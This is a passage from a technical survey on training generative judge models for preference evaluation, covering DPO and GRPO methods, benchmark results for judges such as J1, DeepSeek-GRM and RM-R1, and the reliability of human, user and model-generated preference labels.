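Three of the projects compared a judge trained only by SFT on good judgments with one also trained on pairs. The table gives accuracy in percent. The EvalPlanner figures come from a smaller version trained on 2,500 mathematics questions.

| Judge | Test | Starting model | SFT only | SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Con-J, 7 billion parameters | Creative writing | 53.6 | 54.6 | 72.4 |
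| Con-J, 7 billion | Mathematics | 63.4 | 64.2 | 85.0 |
| Con-J, 7 billion | Code | 61.7 | 63.5 | 70.1 |
| SFR-Judge, 8 billion | Seven pairwise benchmarks | 71.3 | 73.2 | 80.9 |
| EvalPlanner, 70 billion | RewardBench | 84.0 | 86.8 | 90.5 |

The Con-J comparison puts imitation (SFT) at some disadvantage, because a model learns little from copying its own judgments. SFR-Judge is a better test because its good judgments came from a much larger model. SFT accounts for only 1.9 of the 9.6 points SFR-Judge gained.

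The results for FairJudge were different. Yang and colleagues trained it with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with GRPO, and removed one stage at a time. The full 8-billion-parameter judge agreed with human labels 76.8% of the time on a test set, up from 69.6% for its starting model. Agreement was 75.7% without DPO and 74.1% without SFT. During reinforcement learning, the judge may have learned some of what it would otherwise have learned from the pairs.

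Con-J beat a scalar reward model trained on the same labels by 3.0 points on creative writing, but by less than a point on mathematics and code, where the differences were not statistically significant. The 8-billion-parameter SFR-Judge averaged 80.9% on the seven benchmarks, compared with 76.8% for GPT-4o and 69.0% for the 7-billion-parameter Prometheus 2. On six of the seven, Wang and colleagues ran each judge in both presentation orders and reported the better result. This inflates every judge's score, probably most for judges whose verdicts change with the order. SFR-Judge was more consistent than GPT-4o, so reporting the better result is unlikely to explain its lead over GPT-4o.

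The full EvalPlanner reached 93.9% on RewardBench after training on 22,000 synthetic pairs. Its improvement on JudgeBench, a harder benchmark, depended on the starting model. The version built on Llama 3.1 rose only from 50.3% to 50.9%, while the one built on Llama 3.3 rose from 48.6% to 56.6%.

Writing out an assessment added surprisingly little to ordinary pairwise accuracy. A version of Con-J that gave only verdicts did about as well as the full one. When Wang and colleagues prompted the 8-billion-parameter SFR-Judge to skip its assessment, its pairwise average fell by less than a point. The correlation between its scores for single answers and the reference ratings fell more, from 0.68 to 0.58.

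### Training on deliberately biased labels

Written rationales made a larger difference when the training data were misleading. Ye and colleagues took mathematics problems where the preferred answer was correct and the other was wrong. They planted a false clue in a chosen share of the training pairs, so that a judge could fit the labels without checking any mathematics. To create format bias, they had GPT-4o rewrite the correct answers in everyday language and the wrong ones in formal mathematical language. To create verbosity bias, they had it restate the key points of each correct answer and added the restatement to the end.

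They tested the judges on unaltered answers and on answers with the clue reversed, so that, for example, the wrong answer was now the padded one. Con-J outperformed the scalar model when trained on biased data. On the reversed tests, it also clearly beat the version without rationales once more than 20% of the training pairs contained the format clue, or more than 33% contained the verbosity clue.

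The averages on unaltered answers showed only part of this effect. When every training pair contained verbosity bias, the two versions of Con-J had similar overall accuracy. The version without rationales was right in 83.0% of pairs where the better answer was longer and in 47.1% of the others. The full Con-J was right in 68.0% and 58.7%, respectively. Rationales therefore reduced Con-J's reliance on length but did not remove it.

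Some of this resistance came from the starting model. In one format-bias test, Ye and colleagues found that the untrained model correctly judged 85.6% of the cases where Con-J beat the scalar model and 49.8% of the cases where Con-J did worse. Keeping the starting model's judgments helps when they are right and the labels are wrong, but Ye and colleagues note that it could become an obstacle when a developer wants to teach values that differ from the model's existing ones.

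### What fixed pairs cannot teach

An ordinary DPO dataset stays fixed during training, even as the judgments the judge writes change. Suppose the judge at first often prefers the wrong answer to a question about Schrödinger's cat because that answer is more detailed. Training on pairs that contain this mistake will make it rarer. If the judge then starts approving wrong answers because they use technical vocabulary, the loss cannot correct the new mistake directly, because no judgment in the dataset contains it.

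Meanwhile, training keeps correcting the old mistake. In the example with β = 0.1, the bad judgment is already 20 times less likely than at the start, but the gradient on the margin has only fallen from 0.50 to 0.38. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) identifies this mismatch between old pairs and new outputs as the main limitation of standard DPO for policies, and the same reasoning applies to judges.

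EvalPlanner's results suggest that training on judgments from an updated judge helps more than adding pairs from the starting model. One round of DPO on 5,000 questions gave 92.3% on RewardBench, and one round on all 22,000 gave 92.5%. Splitting the same 22,000 questions into two rounds, with the updated judge writing the judgments for the second, gave 93.9%. The two-round version also included an additional training run, which could explain part of its gain.

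Building pairs in advance can also exclude the hardest questions. Saha and colleagues dropped a question if none of the sampled judgments reached the correct verdict, and *Judging the Justification* follows a similar rule. Con-J's hints avoid excluding these questions, but only by giving the model the verdict. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, one of the methods tried in *JURIST*, could be used instead. It learns from individual outputs marked good or bad, so it doesn't need one of each for every question.

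Online DPO addresses the mismatch by collecting new pairs from the current model throughout training, as *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) describes for policies. Training a policy this way requires another judge to decide which of its new answers is better. For a judge in training, a program can sort the new judgments by checking whether each verdict matches the existing preference label. The labels still become outdated, and Wang and colleagues expect to need new ones as the models under evaluation change. Generating judgments during training also takes more computing than reading stored ones. J1, which uses reinforcement learning, generates them at every step, unlike EvalPlanner.

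## How does reinforcement learning teach a judge to reason?

In reinforcement learning, a judge learns from judgments it has just written, so training can correct new mistakes as they appear. A program checks each verdict against the preference label, which is equally easy whether the judge is comparing short stories or calculations. Since 2025, many judges have been trained this way with GRPO, an algorithm DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for training models on mathematics problems.

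### One step of GRPO

Take the two answers about Schrödinger's cat, with a label that prefers the one about superposition. A training step goes as follows:

1. The judge writes eight judgments of the pair. It draws each token at random from its predicted probabilities, so the judgments differ.
2. A program reads the verdict in each judgment and assigns a reward R, which is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
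3. The program converts each reward into an advantage, A = (R − mean) / standard deviation, using the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards.
4. An update to the network makes the tokens of judgments with a positive advantage more likely and those of judgments with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose six of the eight verdicts are correct. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is √(0.75 × 0.25) = 0.433. A correct judgment gets an advantage of 0.25/0.433 = 0.58, and a wrong one gets −0.75/0.433 = −1.73.

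The rarer outcome gets the advantage that is larger in magnitude. If only one of eight verdicts is correct, it gets 2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from the pair. *ReasonGRM* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) skips such pairs and reserves the last stage of training for pairs that the judge still sometimes gets wrong.

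A judgment may run to hundreds of tokens, but it receives a single reward. The program checks only the verdict and doesn't identify which sentence led to it, so every token receives the advantage of the whole judgment, as *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) notes. Older algorithms such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) train a second network to estimate the expected reward at each point in the text. GRPO omits this network, which saves computation.

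Much of the error from sharing one advantage averages out across judgments. In the example, the six correct judgments have a combined advantage of 6 × 0.58 ≈ 3.5 and the two wrong ones about −3.5, so the updates to a phrase that appears in all eight roughly cancel. If the judge writes "superposition is not entanglement" only in judgments that reach the right verdict, that phrase becomes more likely, but so does faulty reasoning that happens to precede a correct verdict.

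The full objective, which *Do Math Reasoning LLMs Help Predict the Impact of Public Transit Events?* (2025) sets out, also limits how far one batch of judgments can move the judge. For each token, training maximises

min(w·A, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A)

Here w is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the judge wrote it, and the clip function keeps w between the two limits. With ε = 0.2, making a token in a correct judgment more likely no longer increases this quantity once w reaches 1.2. GRPO averages the quantity over the tokens in each judgment, and developers usually subtract a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model.

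### J1

Whitehouse and colleagues trained J1 with reinforcement learning on the same 22,000 synthetic pairs as EvalPlanner, which was trained with two rounds of DPO, so the two judges allow an unusually direct comparison of the methods. About 17,000 of the questions come from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and 5,000 from MATH, a set of competition problems. The judge is prompted to write down its criteria, compare the answers and, where useful, draft its own reference answer. It writes five judgments per prompt and receives a reward of 1 for each correct verdict.

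The table gives accuracy in percent, measured in July 2025. The first four models have 70 billion parameters and all start from Llama 3.3. The JudgeBench figures are both-order accuracy, and the rest are one-order accuracy.

| Judge | PPE, human votes | PPE, checked answers | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, no further training | 65.9 | 65.7 | 85.4 | 69.5 | 48.6 |
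| Llama 3.3 distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 66.1 | 71.1 | 86.9 | 80.8 | 46.0 |
| EvalPlanner | 65.6 | 70.2 | 93.8 | 82.1 | 56.6 |
| J1 | 66.3 | 72.9 | 93.3 | 82.7 | 60.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) | 68.0 | 76.5 | 90.6 | 88.6 | 68.9 |

On PPE overall, the larger J1 scored 69.6% and the larger EvalPlanner 67.9%. The gap was wider between the 8-billion-parameter versions, where J1 scored 59.8% and EvalPlanner 54.1%, slightly below the model it was trained from. Almost all of the larger J1's improvement on PPE came from answers that a program can check. Its agreement with human votes rose by only 0.4 points, so training seems to have taught it to find errors more than to predict which answers people prefer.

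The distilled model was trained to imitate 800,000 examples of reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. J1 beat it by 14 points on JudgeBench but by less than 2 on RM-Bench and on PPE's checked answers. Much of J1's lead in both-order accuracy on JudgeBench probably reflects consistency between the two orders rather than better reasoning, because J1 was trained on every pair in both orders.

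Whitehouse and colleagues compared several ways to reduce position bias. One put both orders of each pair in the same training batch. Another gave a reward of 1 only when the judge was correct in both orders. A third used the pointwise version of J1, which cannot have position bias but can give both answers the same score. The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter versions, in percent.

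| Judge | PPE, correct in both orders | PPE, flips or ties | JudgeBench, correct in both orders | JudgeBench, flips or ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, pairwise | 30.2 | 44.1 | 32.3 | 37.4 |
| J1, one order per pair | 38.3 | 36.7 | 36.6 | 32.9 |
| J1, both orders | 39.1 | 36.8 | 42.0 | 27.7 |
| J1, reward for both orders correct | 43.9 | 28.7 | 45.4 | 26.0 |
| J1, pointwise | 53.8 | 9.4 | 57.7 | 8.0 |

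Most of the pointwise judge's large lead on PPE comes from the scoring rule, under which guessing would score 25% for a pairwise judge and up to 50% for a pointwise judge. The pointwise judge scores 58.5% if each tie counts as half a correct verdict, and the pairwise judge trained on both orders averages 58.8% when each order counts separately. The two are about equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the pointwise judge's advantage is that its verdicts are stable.

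Most other changes to the recipe made little difference. Rewarding correct formatting did not help, and neither did asking the judge for an evaluation plan first. A bonus for more varied output made the judgments longer and more repetitive.

One of these ablations gives a rough idea of the noise between training runs. Whitehouse and colleagues added a negative reward for wrong verdicts, and accuracy fell by 2.6 points on RM-Bench and 6.3 points on a 205-pair test of instruction following, but rose by 2.9 points on JudgeBench. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards, so rewards of 1 and −1 produce the same advantages as 1 and 0. Unless the program treated unreadable verdicts differently, these changes are mostly noise, and other differences of a few points may be too.

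A later version, J1-Qwen-32B, learned pairwise and pointwise judging together. Whitehouse and colleagues reported in 2026 that this worked better than training on either alone, and that the judge outperformed DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3 on some benchmarks. In *Think-J*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) tried two methods, one that trained on prepared examples and one that trained on fresh judgments. The first needed an extra critic model to construct good and bad examples, while the second needed only a rule for the reward.

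### DeepSeek-GRM and self-written principles

J1 prompts the judge for criteria but doesn't check whether they are good. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) began by measuring how much good criteria, which it calls principles, could help. On RewardBench's difficult chat questions, Gemma-2-27B, an open model from Google, scored 59.1% with no written principles and 64.0% with principles it wrote itself. It reached 68.0% with principles written by GPT-4o and filtered to keep only those that led GPT-4o to the labelled verdict. GPT-4o's score hardly changed with unfiltered principles and rose from 76.1% to 77.8% with filtered ones. Because the filter used the labels, some of the principles may have hinted at the right answer.

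Their judge, DeepSeek-GRM, learns to write such principles for each question. It reads all the answers together, writes the principles, critiques each answer against them and gives each a score from 1 to 10. For the cat question, a principle might be that the answer names the correct quantum phenomenon. Liu and colleagues call the training method self-principled critique tuning, and it has two stages:

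1. The starting model writes several judgments for each set of answers. The team fine-tunes it on the correct ones, leaving out questions where every attempt succeeded.
2. GRPO gives the judge a reward of 1 if the answer labelled best gets the highest score, and −1 otherwise.

In April 2025, the 27-billion-parameter judge averaged 69.9% across four test sets: RewardBench, the two halves of PPE, and RMB, a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness. The first stage alone gave 68.8%, so reinforcement learning added about a point. It added 2.6 points when the team left out the fine-tuning on judgments. Without self-written principles, the full method reached 67.5%.

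A scalar judge trained from the same base model on compatible data averaged 68.6%. It scored higher than the reasoning judge on PPE's checked answers (66.7% against 59.8%) but much lower on RMB (57.9% against 69.0%).

### Voting over many judgments

A scalar reward model gives the same answer the same score every time, so running it again is pointless. A generative judge can write a different judgment each time, and a developer can combine them. DeepSeek-GRM shuffles the answers before each judgment, then adds up each answer's scores. Each score is a whole number from 1 to 10, so the sum of 32 scores can be any whole number from 32 to 320. This wider range can separate answers that would tie on a single judgment.

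Some of the judgments are poor, but they count as much in the vote as the good ones. Liu and colleagues therefore trained a second, scalar model, which they call a meta reward model, to predict whether a judgment is correct. The vote then uses only the half of the judgments that this model rates highest.

| DeepSeek-GRM, 27 billion parameters (April 2025) | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| One judgment, tokens drawn at random | 67.9 |
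| One judgment, always the most likely token | 69.9 |
| Vote of 8 | 70.6 |
| Vote of 32 | 71.0 |
| Vote of 8, filtered by the second model | 72.0 |
| Vote of 32, filtered by the second model | 72.8 |

Liu and colleagues report a gain of 4.9 points from the first row to the last. A developer who wants only one judgment would use the second row. Compared with that row, 32 judgments add 1.1 points without the second model and 2.9 with it. Going from 8 to 32 judgments quadruples the computation and adds less than a point.

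Liu and colleagues also found that 32 votes from this 27-billion-parameter judge roughly matched a single judgment from DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model, on RewardBench. DeepSeek-V3 uses only about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so the 32 votes take about 23 times as much computation if all the judgments are equally long. However, the smaller model needs much less memory.

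Combining 32 judgments helped J1's pointwise judge much more than its pairwise judge. On PPE, a majority vote raised the 70-billion-parameter pairwise judge from 69.6% to 70.4%, while averaging the scores raised the pointwise judge from 57.8% to 70.0%. Much of the pointwise gain comes from breaking ties. On PPE's checked answers, the pointwise judge rose from 65.0% to 74.8%, but it had originally tied on 13.7% of the pairs. Breaking those ties at random would have brought it to about 71.9% without any extra judgments.

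The small pairwise J1 model writes about 500 tokens per judgment, and the pointwise one writes 300 to 400. Scoring each of two answers 32 times with the pointwise model therefore takes about 22,000 tokens, roughly 45 times as many as one pairwise judgment.

A developer with a fixed budget can also choose which part of the judgment to repeat. *CE-RM* (2026) describes a pointwise judge that first writes criteria and then evaluates the answer against them. Of the combinations sampled in training, four sets of criteria with two evaluations per set worked best. Better criteria therefore seem to help more than additional evaluations under the same criteria, although a few evaluations are needed to keep the score stable.

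### RM-R1 and solving the problem first

In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) had their judge sort each question into one of two types before evaluating the answers. For chat, which includes safety questions, the judge writes a rubric with a weight for each criterion. For mathematics, code and other reasoning tasks, it solves the problem itself and checks both answers against its solution. They first fine-tuned the judge on about 8,700 judgments by two stronger models, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and then trained it using GRPO with rewards of 1 and −1.

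They added the parts one at a time to a 32-billion-parameter model and measured accuracy on RewardBench in May 2025:

| Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Starting model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 85.8 |
| GRPO only | 89.5 |
| GRPO with rubrics | 90.1 |
| GRPO with rubrics and sorting of questions | 90.8 |
| Fine-tuning on stronger models' judgments, then all of the above | 91.4 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning alone is insufficient, although it accounted for 3.7 of the 5.6 points of improvement. The initial fine-tuning also made reinforcement learning more stable. Without it, the judgments of a 14-billion-parameter version grew steadily longer, and its reward dropped sharply near the end of training.

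RewardBench understates the value of reasoning in RM-R1. A version of the model trained only to output the correct verdict scored 90.9% on that benchmark, almost as much as the full RM-R1. But the full RM-R1 scored 79.1% on RM-Bench and 73.0% on RMB, compared with 75.4% and 65.9% for the verdict-only version.

One of the team's examples shows what the fine-tuning added. A user asks about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease, and one answer is a bare list that includes "painful red or yellow skin lesions". A judge trained by GRPO alone rated that answer comprehensive and well organised. RM-R1 gave accuracy 40% of the weight, identified some of the listed symptoms as not typical, and chose the other answer. It also wrongly counted the inclusion of vision loss against the answer, though the disease can cause it by damaging the retina. A reward that depends only on the verdict does not penalise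 this mistake.

### Broader or longer reasoning

Chen and colleagues also varied how many tokens RM-R1 could write, from 512 to 8,192 in both training and testing, and accuracy tended to rise with the limit. Other work suggests that how the judge uses its tokens matters more than how many it writes. ReasonGRM selects training examples by how confident the model was in each token of the reasoning and the answer, which favours direct arguments over long, hesitant ones. It averaged 83.3% on RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB in June 2025, against 81.5% for the best RM-R1. This comparison overstates the method's benefit, because ReasonGRM started from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that already scored 90.4% on RewardBench and reached 92.3% after training.

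In *Beyond Length Scaling*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguished two ways to lengthen a judgment. A broad judgment covers many criteria, and they produced such judgments by sampling several and merging their points. A deep judgment first solves the problem, then uses the solution to examine a few criteria. They fine-tuned versions of an 8-billion-parameter judge on 9,000 examples of broad reasoning, deep reasoning or a mixture, then trained each version with GRPO on 21,000 more. The mixed version, Mix-GRM, used broad judgments for matters of preference and deep ones for questions with a correct answer. The table gives average accuracy in percent over five benchmarks in March 2026.

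| Reasoning in the training examples | Preference, before GRPO | Correctness, before GRPO | Preference, after GRPO | Correctness, after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.2 | 72.2 | 68.9 | 76.4 |
| Broad | 69.3 | 70.2 | 71.0 | 71.5 |
| Deep | 65.9 | 72.8 | 71.0 | 77.7 |
| Mixed (Mix-GRM) | 70.0 | 73.5 | 72.6 | 78.7 |

Before reinforcement learning, each style improved judgments on the kind of question it suited and worsened them on the other. In one of the team's examples, a user asked in Japanese about relations between Afghanistan and Pakistan. The deep judge focused on the history and chose an answer written in English, while the broad judge detected the wrong language. In another example, a chemistry question, the broad judge chose a wrong answer because the answer discussed every option, while the deep judge found the error by working out the reaction.

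After GRPO, the deep judge had caught up with the broad one on preference questions, while the broad judge remained far behind on correctness. A developer choosing one style would therefore do better with deep reasoning. Length explains little of this, since the final judges wrote 702 tokens per judgment with deep reasoning, 824 with broad and 731 with mixed. GRPO also taught Mix-GRM to choose between the styles, raising its use of the intended one from 73% of cases after fine-tuning to 95%, although the reward depended only on the verdict.

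Deeper reasoning helps a judge only to the extent that it can solve the problem. *J1* and RM-R1 reason in text alone, while *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the training to judges that use tools as they reason.

### When reasoning is worth its cost

Reasoning does not always make a judge more accurate. In *Reasoning Is Not Free* (May 2026), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues compared the same Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, with and without reasoning. The models had no special training as judges. Reasoning helped most on mathematics and code. On safety and knowledge questions it helped little and sometimes lowered accuracy, in some cases because the judge brought in irrelevant considerations. Reasoning used 3.4 times as many tokens as a direct verdict on one set of safety prompts and 11.2 times as many on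 a general set.

Zhang and colleagues then trained a small network, called a router, to decide from the question and both answers whether the judge should reason. On data like the router's training data, the judge was as accurate as when it always reasoned, and often more accurate, with about half the compute. On RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench, which were not in the router's training data, the 8-billion-parameter judge averaged 90.0% accuracy with 3.9 times the compute of direct verdicts. The best earlier router reached 88.9% with 3.4 times the compute, so part of the improvement came from using more compute.

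A router can also exceed its computation budget when new questions differ from those it trained on. Giving more weight in training to the examples that needed the most computation reduced this risk. In a test where the new questions took more computation to judge, this kept the router within its budget but lowered its accuracy somewhat.

### How newer judges compare

In March 2026, Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared Mix-GRM with smaller versions of the 2025 judges and with two large general models. The table gives their results in percent. Their RewardBench 2 scores come from judging answers in pairs, so they are not comparable with scores for choosing one answer from four.

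| Judge | Year | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | RMB | PPE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2025 | 95.3 | 91.1 | 93.8 | 79.2 | 76.4 | 87.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2025 | 95.5 | 92.1 | 91.4 | 83.9 | 69.0 | 86.4 |
| Mix-GRM, 8 billion parameters | 2026 | 91.8 | 77.5 | 82.7 | 80.1 | 64.8 | 79.4 |
| Skywork-Reward v0.2, 8 billion (scalar) | 2024 | 93.9 | 79.7 | 72.4 | 74.4 | 61.7 | 76.5 |
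| RM-R1, 7 billion | 2025 | 82.3 | 61.4 | 75.1 | 69.9 | 62.0 | 70.1 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 16 billion | 2025 | 76.8 | 56.0 | 63.5 | 70.8 | 59.1 | 65.2 |

Mix-GRM scores higher than the earlier reasoning judges and used far less training data than DeepSeek-GRM, but the earlier judges started from older base models, which accounts for an unknown part of the gap. The table omits the strongest small scalar judge, the Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 from 2025, which scored higher than Mix-GRM on both RewardBench and RM-Bench. The two general models have far higher average scores than every small judge in the table. A developer who can afford to call such a model for every verdict may gain more by doing so than by training a small judge to reason.

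## How reliable are the preference labels?

Every method described so far trains a judge to match the recorded labels, including the wrong ones. The labels come from paid annotators, users, other language models, or procedures that deliberately make one answer worse than the other, and each source has its own typical errors.

### Paid annotators

Ouyang and colleagues reported in 2022 that the contractors who labelled data for InstructGPT agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. A separate group, which supplied no training data and took no screening test, agreed on 77.3%. Neither group had written the prompts, so both had to guess what the customer wanted.

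HelpSteer3-Preference relied on specialists for its harder prompts. Wang and colleagues required a relevant degree for science prompts, work experience for programming prompts and fluency for prompts in other languages. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part. The prompts came from real chatbot conversations, and two models from a pool of 17 answered each one.

Even specialists need to be told what counts as better, and labels that follow those instructions can still be unsuitable for another purpose. Wang and colleagues asked the programmers to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. A scalar judge trained only on the programmers' labels scored 65.5% on RM-Bench's code questions, while one trained only on science labels scored 68.5%. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the benchmark counts only correctness.

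Researchers often report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. For ratings of preference strength, they use a weighted version that penalises large differences much more than small ones. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong et al., 2024) reports it at three stages of collecting helpfulness ratings, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2024) does the same for direct comparisons. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2024) reports it before any filtering for MultiPref, a dataset with four annotators per pair.

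| Labels | Stage | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, comparisons | Unfiltered | 0.268 |
| HelpSteer2, helpfulness ratings | First collection | 0.465 |
| HelpSteer2, helpfulness ratings | Clearer guidelines, outlying ratings and unreliable annotators removed | 0.706 |
| HelpSteer2, helpfulness ratings | Pairs with large disagreement also removed | 0.791 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, comparisons | Unfiltered | 0.489 |
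| HelpSteer2-Preference, comparisons | Three closest ratings kept, pairs with large disagreement removed | 0.843 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, comparisons | Near-ties also removed | 0.878 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, comparisons | Three closest ratings kept, pairs with large disagreement removed | 0.890 |

The high figures were calculated after filtering, which can produce high agreement by itself. If five annotators chose between two answers by tossing coins, at least three would always agree, and keeping only those three ratings would give perfect agreement. The HelpSteer teams collected three to five ratings per pair on a finer scale, so filtering inflates their figures less than in this example. HelpSteer3-Preference has no published kappa for its raw ratings, so its predecessor's raw figure of 0.489 is probably a better guide than 0.890 to how often specialists agree.

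Judges seem to perform better when trained on filtered labels. A 70-billion-parameter judge scored 66.1% on RewardBench after training on the original HelpSteer data, which had one annotator per answer, and 88.8% after training on HelpSteer2. But stronger models wrote the answers in HelpSteer2, so better labels may not explain the whole gain.

### What 73% agreement implies

Suppose two annotators each pick the better answer with probability p, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so an agreement rate of 73% means that

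p² + (1 − p)² = 0.73

The solution above one half is p = (1 + √(2 × 0.73 − 1)) / 2 = 0.84. Each annotator is right about 84% of the time, so even a perfect judge would match only about 84% of one annotator's labels. A majority vote of three such annotators would be right about 93% of the time.

Figures from Stiennon and colleagues allow a rough check of the formula. Their labellers agreed with one another 72% of the time, and their researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. From these rates, the formula predicts that a labeller and a researcher will agree 72% of the time, and that a majority vote of three labellers will match a researcher 79% of the time. The measured rates were 72% and 77%.

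The calculation assumes that all pairs are equally hard, but agreement between the researchers ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to about 80% on the easiest. Uneven difficulty lowers the ceiling on the share of single labels that a perfect judge can match. In the extreme case, annotators are always right on 46% of pairs and guess at random on the other 54%. They still agree 73% of the time (46% plus half of 54%), but a perfect judge now matches only 73% of single labels. If annotators err independently and do no worse than chance on any pair, the ceiling is between 73% and 84%.

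Annotators' errors are not always independent. If most annotators favor long answers, they will often agree on the wrong one. Their agreement then overstates their accuracy, and a judge with the same bias can match more labels than one that always picks the better answer. The formula also assumes that one answer really is better. When the choice is a matter of taste, p is only the share of people who prefer the more popular answer.

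A judge's accuracy on human labels is hard to interpret without knowing the highest accuracy it could reach. InstructGPT's reward model matched 72.4% of the choices made by labellers whose data it had trained on and 69.6% of other labellers' choices. That leaves plenty of room for improvement if the ceiling is 84% and almost none if it is 73%. The ceiling doesn't apply to benchmarks such as JudgeBench, whose labels come from checking whether the answers are correct.

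### Users

Users' choices are also unstable, even though users know what they meant by their questions. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Only one answer in each pair drew on personal information about the user. Three days later, ten of the participants repeated a total of 75 comparisons and chose the same side in 68.0% of them. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, and a switch to "about the same" counted as a change. Still, other raters are unlikely to agree perfectly with users whose own choices change this often.

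*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some labels record no preference, because the person had none but had to answer. Collecting more such labels would only measure random answers more precisely.

Users can also click without reading. ChatGPT sometimes shows two answers and asks the user to pick one, and the company cannot check each choice. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose generating the two answers with different models, one stronger than the other. They then model how often a user picks the stronger model's answer:

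P(picks stronger model) = ½ + η(μ − ½)

Here μ is how often a fully attentive user would pick the stronger model, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full attention. If μ is 0.7, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 70% of the time and a random clicker 50%. The expectation-maximisation algorithm alternates between estimating each user's η from past choices and updating the estimated distribution of η across all users. The developer then trains only on labels from users whose η is high enough.

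The method needs a long history of choices from each user, because about 6% of users who click at random would pick the stronger model at least 14 times out of 20. It also requires a value for μ, the rate at which an attentive user picks the stronger model. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive if μ is 0.6, or mostly careless if μ is 1. Cai and Li assume in their main analysis that μ is known and the same for everyone, and suggest that experts estimate it from a few tens of labelled pairs. With 40 pairs, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points. A user who sincerely prefers the weaker model's style would also look careless, and their choices would be discounted.

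### Other language models

Labels from language models are cheap and consistent. In a test on 300 prompts, *TaP* (2025) found that human annotators agreed with one another almost 80% of the time and language models more than 90% of the time. By the formula above, 90% agreement would mean that each model is right about 95% of the time. But models that learned from similar text probably share many mistakes, which would violate the formula's assumption of independence.

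Human and model labels agreed up to 90% of the time in the same test, but agreement was much lower when the right choice depended on the user. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a prompted language model that could see the user's stored information matched only 59.6% of users' clear preferences. It chose the personalised answer far more often than the users did. A judge trained on other users' choices matched 72.8%.

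A judge trained on labels from another model also learns that model's errors. GPT-4 labelled two widely used datasets from 2023, UltraFeedback and Nectar. HelpSteer3-Preference (Wang et al.) points out that GPT-4 scored only 86.0% on RewardBench and tends to prefer its own answers and those of models trained to imitate it.

### Constructed pairs

A developer can avoid labelling altogether by producing one answer that ought to be worse. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, described the method that J1 and EvalPlanner later used for general questions:

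1. A language model answers the original instruction.
2. The model writes an altered instruction that is closely related but asks for something different.
3. The model writes a good answer to the altered instruction.
4. The developer records the answer from step 1 as better for the original instruction.

Some preference pairs are made by altering a question and labeling an answer to the altered version as the worse answer to the original. For example, if the original question asks what Schrödinger's cat illustrates, the altered one might ask who Schrödinger was, and a good short biography would be labeled the worse answer. Nobody checks these labels, and they can be wrong, because an answer to a slightly altered question may serve the original just as well. If the alteration is too large, the judge only has to notice that the answer is off topic.

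For mathematics, the developer samples many solutions to a problem with a known answer and pairs one that reaches the answer with one that doesn't. These labels are more trustworthy, but a solution can reach the right answer through faulty steps.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LIBRA*, turned such problems into judging tasks without pairing the solutions. They sampled a solution from a model, labeled it by checking it against the reference answer, and then asked the judge whether it was correct without showing the judge the reference. Because each solution has its own label, the data can record that two solutions are both wrong, which a comparison cannot do.

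Zhou and colleagues first trained their judge, Libra-RM, on judgments by DeepSeek-R1 that matched these labels. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict, minus a penalty for length. The training data also included ordinary reasoning problems for the judge to solve. Their benchmark, Libra Bench, has equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from each of five models, so recognising which model wrote a solution doesn't help a judge. Existing models that reason before answering scored between 73.7% and 78.7% on it, and the others scored between 55.1% and 69.1%.

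It is less clear whether constructed pairs teach finer differences in quality. *Self-Taught Evaluators* trained a 70-billion-parameter judge on answers to altered instructions for five rounds, with no human labels, and raised its RewardBench score from 75.4% to 88.3%. Training the same model on human labels from HelpSteer2 gave 85.6%. But the agreement with people of the judge trained without human labels changed little on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions. It was 77.8% before training and between 77.5% and 79.0% over the five rounds. The same judge's agreement with human ratings from HelpSteer2 rose from 65.5% to 71.0%.

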